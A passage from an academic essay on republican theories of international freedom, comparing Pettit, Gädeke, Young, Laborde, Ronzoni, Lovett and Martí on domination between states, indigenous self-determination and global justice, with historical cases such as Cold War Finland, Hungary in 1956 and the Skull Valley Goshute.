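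Suppose the port contract in the island example is worth 8 million dollars to the neighbour, and the neighbour threatens to close its fish market if the island chooses the rival. If the island can respond only with a boycott that would cost the neighbour 3 million, the neighbour still gains 5 million from a successful threat. If five such islands promise to boycott it together, the cost rises to 15 million and the threat no longer pays. If three of the five then drop out, the cost falls to 6 million and the threat pays again.

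Each member is tempted to drop out, since its boycott harms itself and mostly helps whoever is under threat at the time. Something like this happened after the WTO's meeting in Cancún in 2003. A group of about twenty developing countries, led by Brazil, India and others, opposed an American and European draft on farm trade, and the meeting ended without agreement. Within weeks, several Latin American members that wanted trade deals with the United States, including Colombia, Peru and Costa Rica, had left the group. But the rest held together and remained important in the negotiations.

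A successful bloc can also harm outsiders. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, strengthened its members against the oil companies and the rich countries in the 1970s, but its prices hurt poor countries that imported oil and had no say in its decisions. Pettit's theory would require others to check the power of such a bloc too.

### Sovereign liberties and straight talk

No people can be free in every choice, for the same reason that no person can. Pettit therefore needs an international equivalent of the basic liberties, which he calls the sovereign liberties. These are the choices that every people could exercise at the same time, with protection from outside interference. They allow a people much less than the Peace of Westphalia (1648) allowed princes, who could do more or less what they liked inside their own borders.

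Pettit says more about what the sovereign liberties exclude than about what they contain. No people has a sovereign liberty to interfere with others by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier wrong. Nor may it oppress its own members, take more than its share of common resources such as fish stocks, or add recklessly to climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The International Court of Justice gave a useful list of what the sovereign liberties contain in its Nicaragua judgment, which held that each state may freely choose its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy.

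Pettit uses economic sanctions against a state that annexes territory as an example of interference, because they penalize that choice. But annexing other people's land cannot be a sovereign liberty, since not every people could enjoy it at once. Such sanctions therefore interfere with the aggressor without taking away any freedom it has a claim to.

Other cases are less clear. A country that dams a river on its own territory makes a choice about its own economy, but it may leave a country downstream without water. The two countries cannot both have full control over the river, so someone has to decide what a fair share is. Pettit expects states to work out such questions over a long period of debate and compromise, under an international order that also protects the result. This is circular, because a fair debate requires that weaker states can speak freely, and the order is meant to help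 secure that freedom. The circle need not be vicious if blocs can first give weak states some independence and better rules then strengthen it. But the circularity means that the early rules will probably favour strong states.

Pettit also proposes a test of how much protection is enough. Under this straight-talk test, a people is externally free if its representatives can deal with others frankly, as neither supplicants nor masters. The test allows hard bargaining and allows some delegates to have more influence than others. It also disregards obstacles that nobody could remove even in the long run. A landlocked country will always need its neighbours' ports, for example, but a treaty with a secure right of passage could spare it from pleading for access. Pettit admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test for individuals.

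Cold War Finland shows how a country could fail Pettit's straight talk test. The Finns held their own elections and kept a market economy, but they shared a long border with the Soviet Union. In 1958, Moscow showed its dislike of a new coalition government in Helsinki by withdrawing its ambassador and freezing trade talks, and the government resigned within months. For years afterwards, Finnish politicians and newspapers were careful about what they said of the Soviet Union. Judged only by actual interventions, Finland would look fairly free for most of this period, but its representatives could not talk straight to Moscow.

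### What states should aim for, and within what limits

Pettit gives states and their agencies two sets of aims. One set covers what any world of free peoples would need. States should agree on the sovereign liberties and on the common goods that justify limits on them, and back both with effective international law. They should guard against criminal and terrorist networks and the power of multinational companies. They should cooperate on public health, sustainable development and fair trade, and deal with countries that leave the work to others.

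The other set concerns the world as it is. Where a state fails to protect its people from famine or disease, others should help in a way that gets the state working again without leaving it dependent. Where a state oppresses its citizens, others should try to protect them, if they can do so without too much harm. They should also take in refugees who cannot lead a normal life at home.

Helping others gives the helpers power, so Pettit sets three limits on how they may act. International organisations should keep to aims and procedures that fit standards all their members can recognise, or they may dominate those members. States should give aid and relief together, since a people with a single benefactor may come to depend on its goodwill. States should also base interventions only on standards that are already widely established, such as the most basic human rights, and not on disputed ideals.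 A government may therefore be bad enough to justify a revolution by its own citizens but not an intervention by foreigners.

Cambodia shows both the reason for these limits and the harm they can do. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. It then kept troops in the country for about ten years, behind a government it had installed. This is what Pettit fears from a single rescuer. But no group of states was preparing to stop the killing, and his rule about acting together would have required Cambodians to wait for one. It is hard to believe that waiting would have been better for them. The rule seems more persuasive as a demand on what happens after a rescue, when others can take over from the rescuer, than as a ban on rescue by one state.

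### Non-intervention, Rawls and global distributive justice

The traditional principle of non-intervention requires states to leave one another alone. Pettit objects that this could come about purely through the goodwill of the powerful. A strong state that never interfered with a weaker neighbour would satisfy the principle, however much the neighbour's ministers feared it. The republican ideal is stricter, because it requires limits on the strong state's power. In other ways it is more permissive, since it allows joint action against oppression and accepts interference that is controlled by the state subject to it.

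Rawls's view is closer to Pettit's. Rawls imagines representatives of peoples choosing principles for their relations without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people is. He argues that they would agree to respect one another's independence and equality, keep treaties, fight only in self-defence, honour basic human rights and help societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves well. He does not think they would agree to redistribute wealth continually between peoples. Pettit likewise treats peoples as the main parties and expects assistance to stop once it reaches a set target.

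Rawls and Pettit differ over what keeps the peace. Rawls relies largely on the character of his peoples. He thinks that liberal societies and those he calls decent, which are not democratic but consult their members and respect basic rights, have no reason to attack one another and will come to trust one another. To a republican, this makes the safety of weaker peoples depend on stronger ones remaining reasonable. Pettit wants laws, agencies and blocs that would protect the weak even if the character of the strong changed. The difference is one of emphasis, since Rawls also recommends cooperative organisations, including a body like the United Nations. But Rawls could be satisfied with a durable peace between unequal peoples of good character, while Pettit would also require that the weaker ones be protected if the stronger ones changed.

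Cosmopolitan theories of distributive justice go further than either of them. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that the principles of fair distribution Rawls had proposed for a single society should apply to the whole world, because countries now share one economy and nobody deserves the advantage of being born in a country with oil. On this view, a large gap between average incomes in two countries can be unjust even if both govern themselves well and neither has any power over the other. Under Pettit's theory, such a gap is not unjust in itself.

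One argument in Pettit's favour is that continual redistribution would need an agency able to collect money from unwilling states, and poor states might have no more control over it than they have over the IMF. A cosmopolitan can answer that the poor are already at the mercy of the rich, and that a child born in a poor country has fewer chances through no fault of her own, whether or not anyone dominates her. I do not think republican theory can answer the point about the child, because she may be free in the republican sense and still be poor. How far the two views differ in practice depends on how easily wealth turns into power. If a rich state can nearly always use its wealth to push poorer ones around, Pettit will have to support a good deal of redistribution too.

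### Do states have an interest in it?

Pettit claims that one advantage of his ideal is that states would serve their own interests by pursuing it. Every people has reason to want protection from domination, and he does not ask governments to care as much about foreigners as about their own citizens. The claim is plausible for weak states but less so for strong ones, which already have most of the protection they need and would have to give up an advantage.

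A strong state might still want such rules as insurance against its own decline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its power over weaker countries is worth 10 units a year to it, and that being dominated would be worth −100. If it expects to be weak in a given future year with probability *p* and strong otherwise, a world without rules is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to it in that year, which is negative if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A government that takes decline seriously should then prefer the rules, though one that thinks only about the next election probably will not.

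Accepting international rules as insurance against future weakness also makes sense for a strong state only if it believes that the institutions will outlast its dominance. Rules that it keeps today out of self-restraint may not bind the next strong state. The record of the International Court of Justice and the WTO gives it limited reason to believe that the institutions will last, partly because strong states have themselves weakened them.

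Pettit's other argument from interest is that states lose esteem when they openly break common standards. The Nicaragua case suggests that this loss is real but that a government will accept it when it cares enough about the outcome. Strong states therefore have some reason to accept Pettit's order, mostly in matters where they gain little from domination. In other matters, weaker states will probably have to make domination burdensome for strong states.

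Governments that oppress their own people have even less to gain. As Bohman notes, Pettit's order would not give oppressive states the protection it gives representative ones, which are effective states whose people control what they say and do. The old principle of non-intervention better serves a dictator who wants foreigners to leave him alone.

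## Which states and peoples have a claim not to be dominated

People ruled by a dictator may have a claim not to be dominated by outsiders, even if the dictator himself deserves little sympathy. Pettit thinks every people has such a claim, however its state works, but his proposed international order gives full protection only to representative states. This leaves people who live under undemocratic or failed states in an uncertain position, along with peoples who have no state.

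### Why Pettit protects only representative states

Gädeke finds two reasons in Pettit's work, one of which concerns what a people is. If citizens control their state, its decisions are theirs, so an outsider who controls the state also controls them. But if a clique has captured the state, an outsider who controls the clique dominates only the clique. The citizens are then just a collection of individuals, whom the outsider may or may not harm.

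Pettit's other reason is that protecting an oppressive government from all outside power could leave it free to murder its subjects. He says it would be "madness" to hold up such protection as an ideal. Outside domination might even do some good, for instance if a foreign government could force a dictator to release political prisoners. Pettit objects to the domination of a state only because of the harm it does to individual citizens, and he thinks gains to individuals can outweigh that harm.

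How many states this leaves unprotected depends on what counts as representing a people. In Pettit's terms, a responsive representative acts on people's instructions or answers to them at elections. An indicative representative, such as a random sample of citizens, is likely to decide as the people would. Pettit has suggested that an undemocratic government can represent its people in the indicative sense if it does not oppress them.

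Pettit sets a lower bar in *International Representation by State-independent Bodies*, a paper that draws on his 2023 book *The State*. He argues that a state represents its people if they see enough benefit in the order it provides to go along with it for reasons other than fear. Only a regime that rules by terror alone fails this test. Most of today's autocracies would probably pass, since even unpopular governments usually provide courts, roads and some security. The paper is about who may speak for a people in international organisations. If Pettit applied the same test to claims against domination, his dispute with Gädeke would narrow greatly. He would then also have to explain what the citizens of an autocracy lose when outsiders dominate their state, since they already have little control over it.

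### What it means to dominate a group

Gädeke first asks what it could mean to dominate any group, and then whether outsiders can dominate a people under a dictator. On a reductionist account, a group is just its members, so "Russia dominated Poland" is shorthand for a statement about many individual Poles. This account keeps the focus on persons, but it makes any separate claim on behalf of a state redundant, even if the state is a democracy.

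On a collectivist account, a group has a mind that exists over and above its members. A state could then have a claim in its own right, but it is unclear what this mind is or how citizens take part in its thinking. The account also makes the state's freedom independent of anyone else's.

Gädeke prefers an account that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. On this view, a group can hold judgements that differ from those of its members, even though it forms them entirely from its members' reasoning. Suppose that three ministers govern a small island and have agreed to make health care free if both the treasury can afford it and the cost to patients is now keeping people from treatment. They vote as follows.

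| | Can the treasury afford it? | Does cost keep people from treatment? | Make health care free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each minister is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. To act as a single rational agent, the cabinet needs a way to notice and remove this inconsistency. Pettit describes a procedure in which members take a straw vote, compare the result with what they have already decided, and then vote on which judgement to give up. If the ministers stand by their findings on cost and need, the cabinet will make health care free although two of the three oppose it. With three conditions, it could adopt a policy that every minister opposes, provided each rejected a different condition. The cabinet's judgement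 still depends on what the ministers think. If Minister B came to doubt that the treasury could pay, the majority would no longer accept both conditions.

Suppose a foreign lender can block the policy. The islanders lose a choice they could only make together, though each islander's private liberties may be untouched. Their government may drop the plan before the lender objects, and it will carry less weight in negotiations. Gädeke concludes that outsiders can dominate people as members of a group without dominating them individually, and that this is a distinct wrong. This account does not require a group mind, because the people wronged are the islanders.

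### The power to remake a state

People who live under a dictator less obviously take part in any such shared reasoning. Gädeke points out that Pettit's own theory of groups allows for members so passive that the leaders need only keep them pacified, as long as those members retain some power to protest. By that standard, a dictator's subjects may qualify. But most citizens cannot protest by leaving their state, as members of a club can by leaving the club. She therefore considers that these citizens may have no share in their state's decisions, and bases her argument on a power they would still have.

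A population living under common institutions could bring them under its control and begin to act as a people. Gädeke calls this ability its constitutive power. Pettit recognises it too, since he describes such a population as a potential collective agent.

In Gädeke's example, a dictator rules a small country, A, which is at the mercy of a much stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow him and set out to build a free state. They can succeed only if B approves or does not care, so B had power over the people of A all along, as well as over their dictator.

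Hungary in 1956 fits this description closely. Its communist government was not a representative state, and on a strict reading of Pettit the Soviet Union dominated only the Hungarian party leadership. That October, an uprising brought in a government under Imre Nagy that promised free elections and announced that Hungary would leave the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet troops crushed the uprising within two weeks, and the Hungarians, who had never controlled their state, lost the chance to gain control of it.

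Gädeke thinks creditors can take away the same power if they can make a government rebuild its institutions in return for urgent loans. Citizens may protest, but they cannot control a foreign lender as they might their own government.

This is a good answer to the claim that there is no people to dominate under a dictatorship. It applies most clearly to power over the state as a whole. Some outside power affects only the rulers. For example, freezing the foreign bank accounts of a dictator's family may leave the people as able to remake their state as before. But a government that can freeze a dictator's money can usually freeze an elected successor's too.

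### Whether benefits can justify domination

Pettit could accept all this and still say that some oppressed people are better off under outside domination. The philosophers Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni also allow that, in exceptional cases, outsiders may breach a state's freedom in order to reduce domination overall.

Gädeke replies that the gains and losses are very hard to add up. Even a dictatorship may protect its citizens, for example by enforcing contracts and keeping the currency stable against powerful foreign interests. Outside power can also strengthen domestic oppressors. Critics of democracy promotion argue that elections introduced under foreign pressure often entrench existing elites and take basic economic questions out of politics.

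She also asks who would judge whether a strong state's power over a weaker one does enough good. If the strong state judges this for itself, the weaker state is already subject to its discretion. The strong state may have excellent reasons, but its power is still not under anyone else's control.

Her most basic objection is that domination is a continuing relation, whereas interference is an event that a state can in principle carry out once for a particular purpose. Outsiders cannot limit domination in this way, because once they have unchecked power over a country, they can use it for other purposes later. A foreign protector who gets prisoners released this year may want a naval base next year. The prisoners do benefit, as a slave benefits from a kind master, but the protector still has unchecked power over the country.

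### What remains of humanitarian intervention

Gädeke's view leaves room for outsiders to intervene when a government kills its citizens. She rules out domination, but interference need not be dominating if common institutions control the states carrying it out. Every state, democratic or not, would belong to these institutions as an equal. Because governments might use the institutions to serve themselves, she wants them to include citizen panels and procedures that let both individuals and peoples challenge their decisions. She also thinks that peoples are entitled to help with building better institutions at home, with funding that does not depend on a donor's goodwill.

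No such institutions now govern the use of force. The nearest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which in March 2011 authorised member states to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. The NATO-led air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed him in October. Russia and China, which had abstained in the vote, complained that NATO had gone well beyond its mandate. Libyans could not hold the coalition to that mandate, and the Council's five permanent members can veto any similar resolution against themselves. By Gädeke's standard, even this authorised intervention was largely an exercise of unchecked power.

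Gädeke's theory offers less help to a government that must decide now whether to stop a massacre. A strong state has the power to invade its weaker neighbour whether or not it uses that power, so staying out leaves the neighbour just as dominated. A rescue is an exercise of arbitrary power, but that alone does not make it worse than letting people die. Her argument applies more directly to the aftermath. Good reasons for intervening do not entitle a rescuer to stay in charge, and it should submit to control by others as early as it can.

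Gädeke acknowledges that she and Pettit may not differ much in practice. Pettit sees advantages in treating some unrepresentative states as legitimate members of international bodies, since those states may come to apply at home the principles they endorse abroad, and their citizens gain somewhere to appeal. For Gädeke, the claim behind their membership does not depend on such advantages, so a people keeps its claim even when its bad government stops being useful to the powerful.

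### Peoples that do not have a state

Gädeke's argument depends on people sharing institutions that they could make their own. It is harder to apply to Somalia after 1991, where the central government had collapsed and there were few institutions to take over. It offers even less support for the claim of a people living within a state that others control, such as the Sámi, who are small minorities in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia.

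Pettit's definition of a people creates a similar problem because it implies that a people cannot exist without a state. An indigenous nation with its own tribal authority may qualify, but one whose government a colonial power has destroyed apparently does not. A colonial power could then weaken a nation's claim not to be dominated by destroying its government more thoroughly, which is an unacceptable result for a theory of freedom.

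A people can have its own government and still be dominated. In *United States v. Wheeler* (1978), the American Supreme Court said that the sovereignty of Native American tribes lasts only as long as Congress allows. In the 1950s and 1960s, Congress had ended federal recognition of more than a hundred tribes and bands. A tribe may run its own courts and schools for decades without interference, but it does so at the discretion of a legislature elected mostly by other people. *Domination and Global Political Justice* (Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore 2015) lists indigenous peoples under the rule of settler states among the main present-day cases of domination.

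### Young's relational self-determination

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young started from the situation of indigenous peoples. *Self-determination as non-domination* (Young 2005) applies to peoples the distinction Pettit drew for persons between non-interference and non-domination. Self-determination is usually understood as non-interference, meaning that a people has its own territory and outsiders have no authority over what happens inside it.

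Young objects that peoples are rarely separate enough for non-interference to protect them. They live among one another and share rivers, labour markets and roads, so a stronger people can, without giving orders, set the conditions under which a weaker one must act. She thinks the United States has this kind of power over Mexico, although it seldom interferes directly in Mexican government. Her idea of domination is somewhat broader than Pettit's, since it covers the effects of unequal interdependence as well as deliberate interference. Non-interference also stops outsiders from helping people whom their own group oppresses.

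In Young's alternative, a self-determining people sets its own goals and pursues them while respecting the others it lives alongside. Outsiders should normally stay out of its affairs, but those it harms may demand to negotiate. Peoples that affect one another should settle disputes and deal with shared problems as equals in joint bodies. These bodies may also decide that intervention is necessary to stop one people dominating another or to protect members of a group from other members.

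Indigenous claims fit this model better than they fit the model of a sovereign state. Most indigenous peoples live in small communities scattered among other people, and Young observes that almost none of them want to secede. They want control over land and resources, and protection for their languages and customs. Many also ask the surrounding state to help pay for their governments, schools and clinics. Critics see this as inconsistent with wanting to govern themselves, but it is inconsistent only if self-determination means having nothing to do with others. If it means freedom from domination, a people too poor to run its own institutions may need support to be free. That support must be a secure right, because a state that can cut it off at will gains another form of control.

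Young thinks such relations call for an unusual kind of federalism. The members would not all need the same powers, just as Quebec differs in some respects from other Canadian provinces. A people's territory could consist of separate towns and districts, and neighbouring units could deal with each other without going through a central government.

A 2017 New Zealand law created a small example of shared rule. It recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, represented by two guardians, one nominated by the river's Māori tribes and one by the government. But an ordinary majority in parliament could repeal the law, so the arrangement depends partly on the larger group's goodwill.

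The river case also bears on Kramm's argument in *The role of political ontology for Indigenous self-determination*, which uses Young's federalism to address conflicts between ontologies, or basic views of what exists. If one side regards a river as an ancestor and the other regards it as a water supply, a joint body that can discuss only cubic metres has already adopted the second view.

### Young on Israel and Palestine

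Young tested her account on Israelis and Palestinians by comparing three possible futures. She supported a Palestinian state but doubted that two fully separate states would end domination, because Israel would remain far stronger militarily and economically, and the two peoples would still share scarce water and a regional economy. A border would also do nothing about discrimination against Palestinians in Israel, who made up more than a fifth of its citizens.

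A single secular state with equal rights for every individual would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would recognize neither Jews nor Palestinians as a people. Jews would fear becoming a minority, and Palestinians would fear the greater wealth and power Jews would start with.

Young preferred a federation of many small Jewish and Palestinian units, and some that belonged to neither people. All citizens would have equal civil and political rights. Jerusalem might be its own district, and neighbouring towns would cooperate directly. Because Jews are a minority in the Middle East, she thought their security would eventually require wider regional institutions too. She offered this as an aid to political imagination, not as a peace plan, and admitted she had no answer to how Palestinian refugees should return.

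Young's criticism of separation has held up better than her alternative, a federation. Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the crossings, so the withdrawal did not free Gaza's inhabitants from Israeli power. Young suggests that the federation's centre need handle little beyond the constitution, the currency, trade, labour standards and the environment. She does not say who would command the army and the police, which is a serious gap because no other question matters more to whether one people could dominate the other. The Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed have made it even harder to imagine either people trusting the other with armed force.

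### Membership and minorities within a people

Pettit defines a people as more or less all the adult permanent residents of a state, so it is fairly easy to tell who belongs. Young defines peoples as groups that see themselves as distinct, and she accepts that their edges are blurred and that some individuals belong to more than one. Somebody must still decide who can vote, live on a people's land or inherit a house there.

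The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, had a rule from 1939 that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, challenged it. Her children had grown up in the Pueblo but could not vote there or inherit her home. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal law did not allow her to sue the Pueblo over the rule in federal court. On the non-interference model, this was the right result. A republican has to take Martinez's position seriously, since she lived under a rule she apparently had no effective way to contest. But if federal judges could rewrite the Pueblo's membership rules, the Pueblo would be subject to a power it did not control.

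Young would give the decision to a body on which both peoples sat as equals. This would improve on either extreme as long as people like Martinez had a voice in it, since a body made up only of leaders might protect the leaders.

Some indigenous scholars make a similar criticism of non-interference from within the movement for self-determination. Kuokkanen (2025), in *It's about all relations*, proposes a theory of relational freedom that starts from the ways domination falls hardest on women and gender-diverse people, including through violence and environmental harm. Kuokkanen (2026), in *Indigenous Gender Justice and Self Determination*, uses Young's work on structural injustice to develop her earlier argument that self-determination is impossible without gender justice. On her view, a people whose men still dominate its women has not yet achieved self-determination, even if it has freed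 itself from the state. It would not follow that the state should step in, since the state has often been another source of the harm.

Others think Young concedes too little to nations. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* argues that her rejection of nationalism is untenable, and that a nationalism without fixed ideas of national character would suit her theory better. Young wants oppressed groups to have the autonomy to develop their own voice, which for an indigenous people is hard to distinguish from a national cause.

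### Affected neighbours and competing jurisdictions

The Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a people with little more than a hundred members and a reservation in the Utah desert, agreed in the 1990s to lease land to a group of power companies for storing highly radioactive waste. Utah's government and some members of the band opposed the plan. The federal nuclear regulator granted a licence in 2006, but the Interior Department refused the approvals the project needed, and the companies eventually gave up. In *Skull Valley Crossroads*, Davies (2009) uses the dispute to examine a long-standing conflict in American law between the tribes' inherent sovereignty and the federal government's power and duty to protect them.

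Young's principle gives Utah's residents a right to negotiate over waste near their homes. It gives the Goshute the same right over the army's chemical and biological weapons testing ground next to their reservation, for which nobody had asked their permission. Equal status in these negotiations could mean one vote per people, so that a hundred Goshute would count for as much as more than two million other Utahns, or one vote per person, so that the other Utahns could always outvote the Goshute. An independent arbitrator could avoid both problems, but only if neither side controlled the appointment.

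Levy (2008), in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*, objects more generally that non-domination concerns the merits of decisions, whereas a theory of federalism must explain who has jurisdiction to make them. The objection is not quite fair to republicans, who care about who controls a power as well as how its holder uses it, but part of it holds. If Utah, the Goshute and the federal government were each accountable to their own members, the principle of non-domination would not determine which of them should license a waste store. It supports some jurisdiction for the Goshute, because they would otherwise be a permanent minority under other people's decisions, but it does not determine where that jurisdiction should end.

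### Secession and the refusal to share power

Young's model depends on the stronger people agreeing to share power. Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025) argue in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self determination* that everyone could gain from such an arrangement, because combining indigenous autonomy with participation in the wider society would make democracy more inclusive. Resurgence theorists are less hopeful and oppose negotiating within the state's existing structures. They want indigenous peoples to rebuild their own communities independently. Murphy, in *Indigenous Peoples and the Struggle for Self-Determination*, recommends working both inside and outside state institutions, through cooperation in some places and confrontation in others. This seems the sounder republican strategy, since a people with several sources of power depends less on the goodwill of any one government.

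If the state still refuses, a people's obvious threat is to secede, but international law gives secession little support. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises a right to self-determination and to the means of financing self-government, but adds that nothing in it authorises the break-up of existing states. Chetty (2023), in *The Theory and Practice of Self Determination*, illustrates the underlying problem by comparing a world with one state to a world with a thousand. Without self-determination, nothing would limit empire, but if every people had a right to form a state, borders could multiply endlessly.

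Young hoped to avoid this choice by loosening the sovereignty of all states. But a people that a brutal government has persecuted for decades cannot be expected to wait for that change, and its claim to leave seems strong on republican grounds. Leaving does not by itself secure freedom for those inside the new border. South Sudan became independent in 2011 after decades of war with governments in Khartoum, and by the end of 2013 it was in a civil war fought largely along ethnic lines.

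## Free states or a global republic

South Sudan's independence gave its people their own state but did not make them free. Republicans disagree about how much freedom a world of separate states could secure even if every state governed well. Statist republicans want each people to have a strong state, with international rules to protect it. Cosmopolitan republicans think borders matter less, though they mean different things by this.

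People use the word "cosmopolitan" for answers to two different questions. One is whether people owe foreigners the same economic justice that they owe their fellow citizens. In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, Lovett (2016) takes economic justice to include income, wealth, working conditions, economic opportunities and control over the means of production. The other question is whether there should be political institutions with authority over states. Someone could want a world authority to control nuclear weapons and still think that rich countries owe poor ones little more than emergency relief. Lovett takes nearly the opposite position. He thinks duties of economic justice are as strong towards foreigners as towards compatriots, but he sees no feasible alternative to the system of states for now. He expects governments to apply the same principles through very different policies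 at home and abroad.

In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) similarly distinguishes moral from institutional cosmopolitanism. She thinks republicans must be cosmopolitans at the most basic moral level, because each person has a claim against everyone else not to be dominated. This does not imply a global government. If people are safest in republics they control themselves, the best way to honour everyone's equal claim may be to give the citizens of each republic special duties to one another.

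### Laborde and Ronzoni on free states

In *What Is a Free State?* (2016), Laborde and Ronzoni argue, as Lovett reports, that only states can give people a reliable legal order, control over their rulers and equal standing all at once. Citizens can control a government only if it is close enough to them, its procedures are simple enough to follow, and enough people pay attention. Ronzoni grants that today's states have many flaws and calls them only the best approximation available. She would also let peoples redraw their borders through open democratic procedures.

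Globalisation weakens this control. Ronzoni gives the example of a company that exploits workers in a poor country through an international supply chain. The company can do so partly because it has pressed that country's government to keep labour standards low or overlook violations. It can also threaten to leave countries with stronger protections, and their governments may weaken the rules before it makes any threat, so workers in both kinds of country lose. Ronzoni borrows the term "post-democracy" from the sociologist Colin Crouch for a state that still holds elections but makes its most important decisions to satisfy investors and other outsiders.

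International organisations can make this worse. Laborde and Ronzoni argue that powerful countries shaped bodies such as the WTO to their own advantage, while weak countries had little choice but to join and have little influence inside. They therefore want a good deal of international regulation, but with the aim of giving power back to states. Ronzoni's model comes from the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that a country cannot combine democracy, national independence and fully globalised markets. Rodrik proposes a new version of the Bretton Woods settlement of 1944, which promoted trade while allowing governments to restrict movements of capital. Laborde and Ronzoni's own proposals include a tax on financial transactions, a more democratic WTO and a global resource dividend, which would charge for the use of natural resources to fund help for the poor.

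Laborde and Ronzoni ask more of rich countries than Pettit does. His duty of assistance ends once a people can govern itself. They add a continuing duty to make sure that the rules of the world economy do not undo what assistance achieved.

Laborde made an earlier argument for such duties in *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2013, first published 2010), which introduced the idea of capability-denying domination. Capabilities, a term from Amartya Sen, are the things a person is actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished, healthy or literate. Domination is capability-denying if it deprives people of the most basic of these. Laborde wants to curb the global inequalities that support this kind of domination, which is a narrower aim than equalising incomes. She would object to a gap that let a foreign creditor close a poor country's clinics, but probably not to the gap between Norway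 and Portugal. If the list of basic capabilities were long enough, few large gaps between countries would be harmless, and her position would come close to Lovett's.

### The freedom that poor people trade away

Lovett thinks that most statist republicans rely on one underlying argument, which each of them presents only in part. He reconstructs it in seven steps:

1. Freedom from domination requires services, such as a reliable legal system, that only states can provide.
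2. A state avoids dominating its people only to the extent that it answers to them democratically.
3. A very poor state may be unable to protect its people from domination.
4. Rich states cannot do the job for it, because they would not answer to its people. They must help it to become able to do so itself. Lovett calls this the duty of assistance.
5. Economic inequality among citizens weakens their control over their own state.
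6. Citizens therefore owe one another enough equality to keep that control. This is the duty of civic equality.
7. The duty of civic equality is more demanding than the duty of assistance and different in kind, so people owe more to compatriots than to foreigners.

On this argument, inequality of wealth between countries does not matter in itself. If Norwegians are roughly equal among themselves and the Portuguese are too, both peoples can control their governments.

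Lovett's main objection is that poverty can also expose individuals to domination directly, whatever their state is like. People value freedom from domination, but they also need food, shelter, schooling and medical care. Someone who needs HIV treatment but has no money, insurance or public entitlement to it may reasonably take a job under a boss who can treat her as he likes. Lovett's examples are sweatshop workers and people who go to rich countries as undocumented workers. The argument requires only that goods have diminishing returns, so the less of other goods a person has, the more freedom she will give up for a little more of them. Inequality can have the same effect, because some people's success raises everyone's idea of what they need.

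Lovett argues that these workers' consent is a reason not to take away the option they chose, since that would leave them worse off, but it is no reason against giving them better options. If an unscrupulous multinational dominates whichever employees it can, he sees no reason to care less about its victims abroad than about those at home. He also thinks that protecting individuals from this kind of exploitation requires more equality than keeping a state democratic does. A country that met this larger duty would therefore also meet the duties of assistance and civic equality.

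Laborde and Ronzoni could accept this mechanism and reply that the worker's own state should protect her, through labour law and public services. Lovett agrees that stronger states would help. They still disagree about poor people whose state already works tolerably well. When Lovett wrote, about 300 million people in India lived on less than $1.25 a day. On the statist argument, India was already a democracy, so aid should go first to countries where poverty blocked democracy. On Lovett's view, poor Indians had a strong claim because employers could so easily exploit them. Extreme poverty in India has since fallen sharply, but the same question arises wherever a democracy has many poor citizens. For Zimbabwe, then under Robert Mugabe, both sides would have supported economic and political help, but Lovett would have given priority to the economy and the statists to political reform.

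Lovett's earlier paper, *Republican Global Distributive Justice* (2010), explained why republicanism should be more cosmopolitan than much of liberalism. Many liberals in Rawls's tradition treat justice as something that members of a cooperative scheme owe one another. On this view, two business partners owe each other a fair share of the profits but owe a stranger none. For republicans, the stranger has a claim against the partners if their conduct subjects her to domination, even though she never joined the business.

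The 2010 paper also gives a rule for foreign aid. Lovett wants every country to pay its residents the highest unconditional basic income it can sustain, so that nobody has to accept domination to meet their basic needs. Rich countries should then increase aid until another dollar would reduce domination no more abroad than at home. Suppose each billion dollars spent at home would enable 60,000 people to leave an employer who dominates them, while successive billions spent abroad would enable 200,000, 150,000, 100,000 and 50,000 people to do so. Under this rule, the country should send three billion abroad and spend the rest at home. Rich countries gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in aid in 2024, and the rule would almost certainly require much more.

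The rule counts only the total amount of domination, so it could justify putting a few thousand people in a foreign agency's power if that freed millions elsewhere. Gädeke's objections to justifying domination by its benefits apply to it. Lovett also worries that countries receiving aid under the rule would depend on the whims of donors, and he suggests global institutions that collect and distribute aid under public rules. His answer to the question about economic duties thus leads him some way towards supporting institutions above the state.

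Republicans also disagree about borders. Lovett argues that if poor workers could move more easily, employers in their own countries would find it harder to exploit them. He accepts that open borders might damage democracy in the receiving countries, and that this would be a reason against them. The political theorist Szilárd Tóth argues in *Republicanism and the legitimacy of state border controls* (2023) that non-domination supports keeping border controls as strongly as it supports dismantling them, with exceptions such as the duty to admit refugees. Republicans who appeal to non-domination alone may therefore be unable to say how open borders should be.

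### Martí's global republic

In *A Global Republic to Prevent Global Domination*, the legal philosopher José Luis Martí (2010) gives a cosmopolitan answer to the question about institutions. He starts from what Jeremy Waldron calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. This is why people within a country need laws and a way of making them. Martí thinks that humanity is now in the same position. For example, each state gains if the others cut their carbon emissions, but also gains by not cutting its own. A single tax haven can help people everywhere to escape their taxes.

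He argues that people outside a state can have legitimate claims over what it does. Europeans have a claim over how Russia guards its nuclear reactors, and everyone had a claim over how Mexico dealt with the first cases of swine flu in 2009. If states are fully sovereign, these outsiders have no say.

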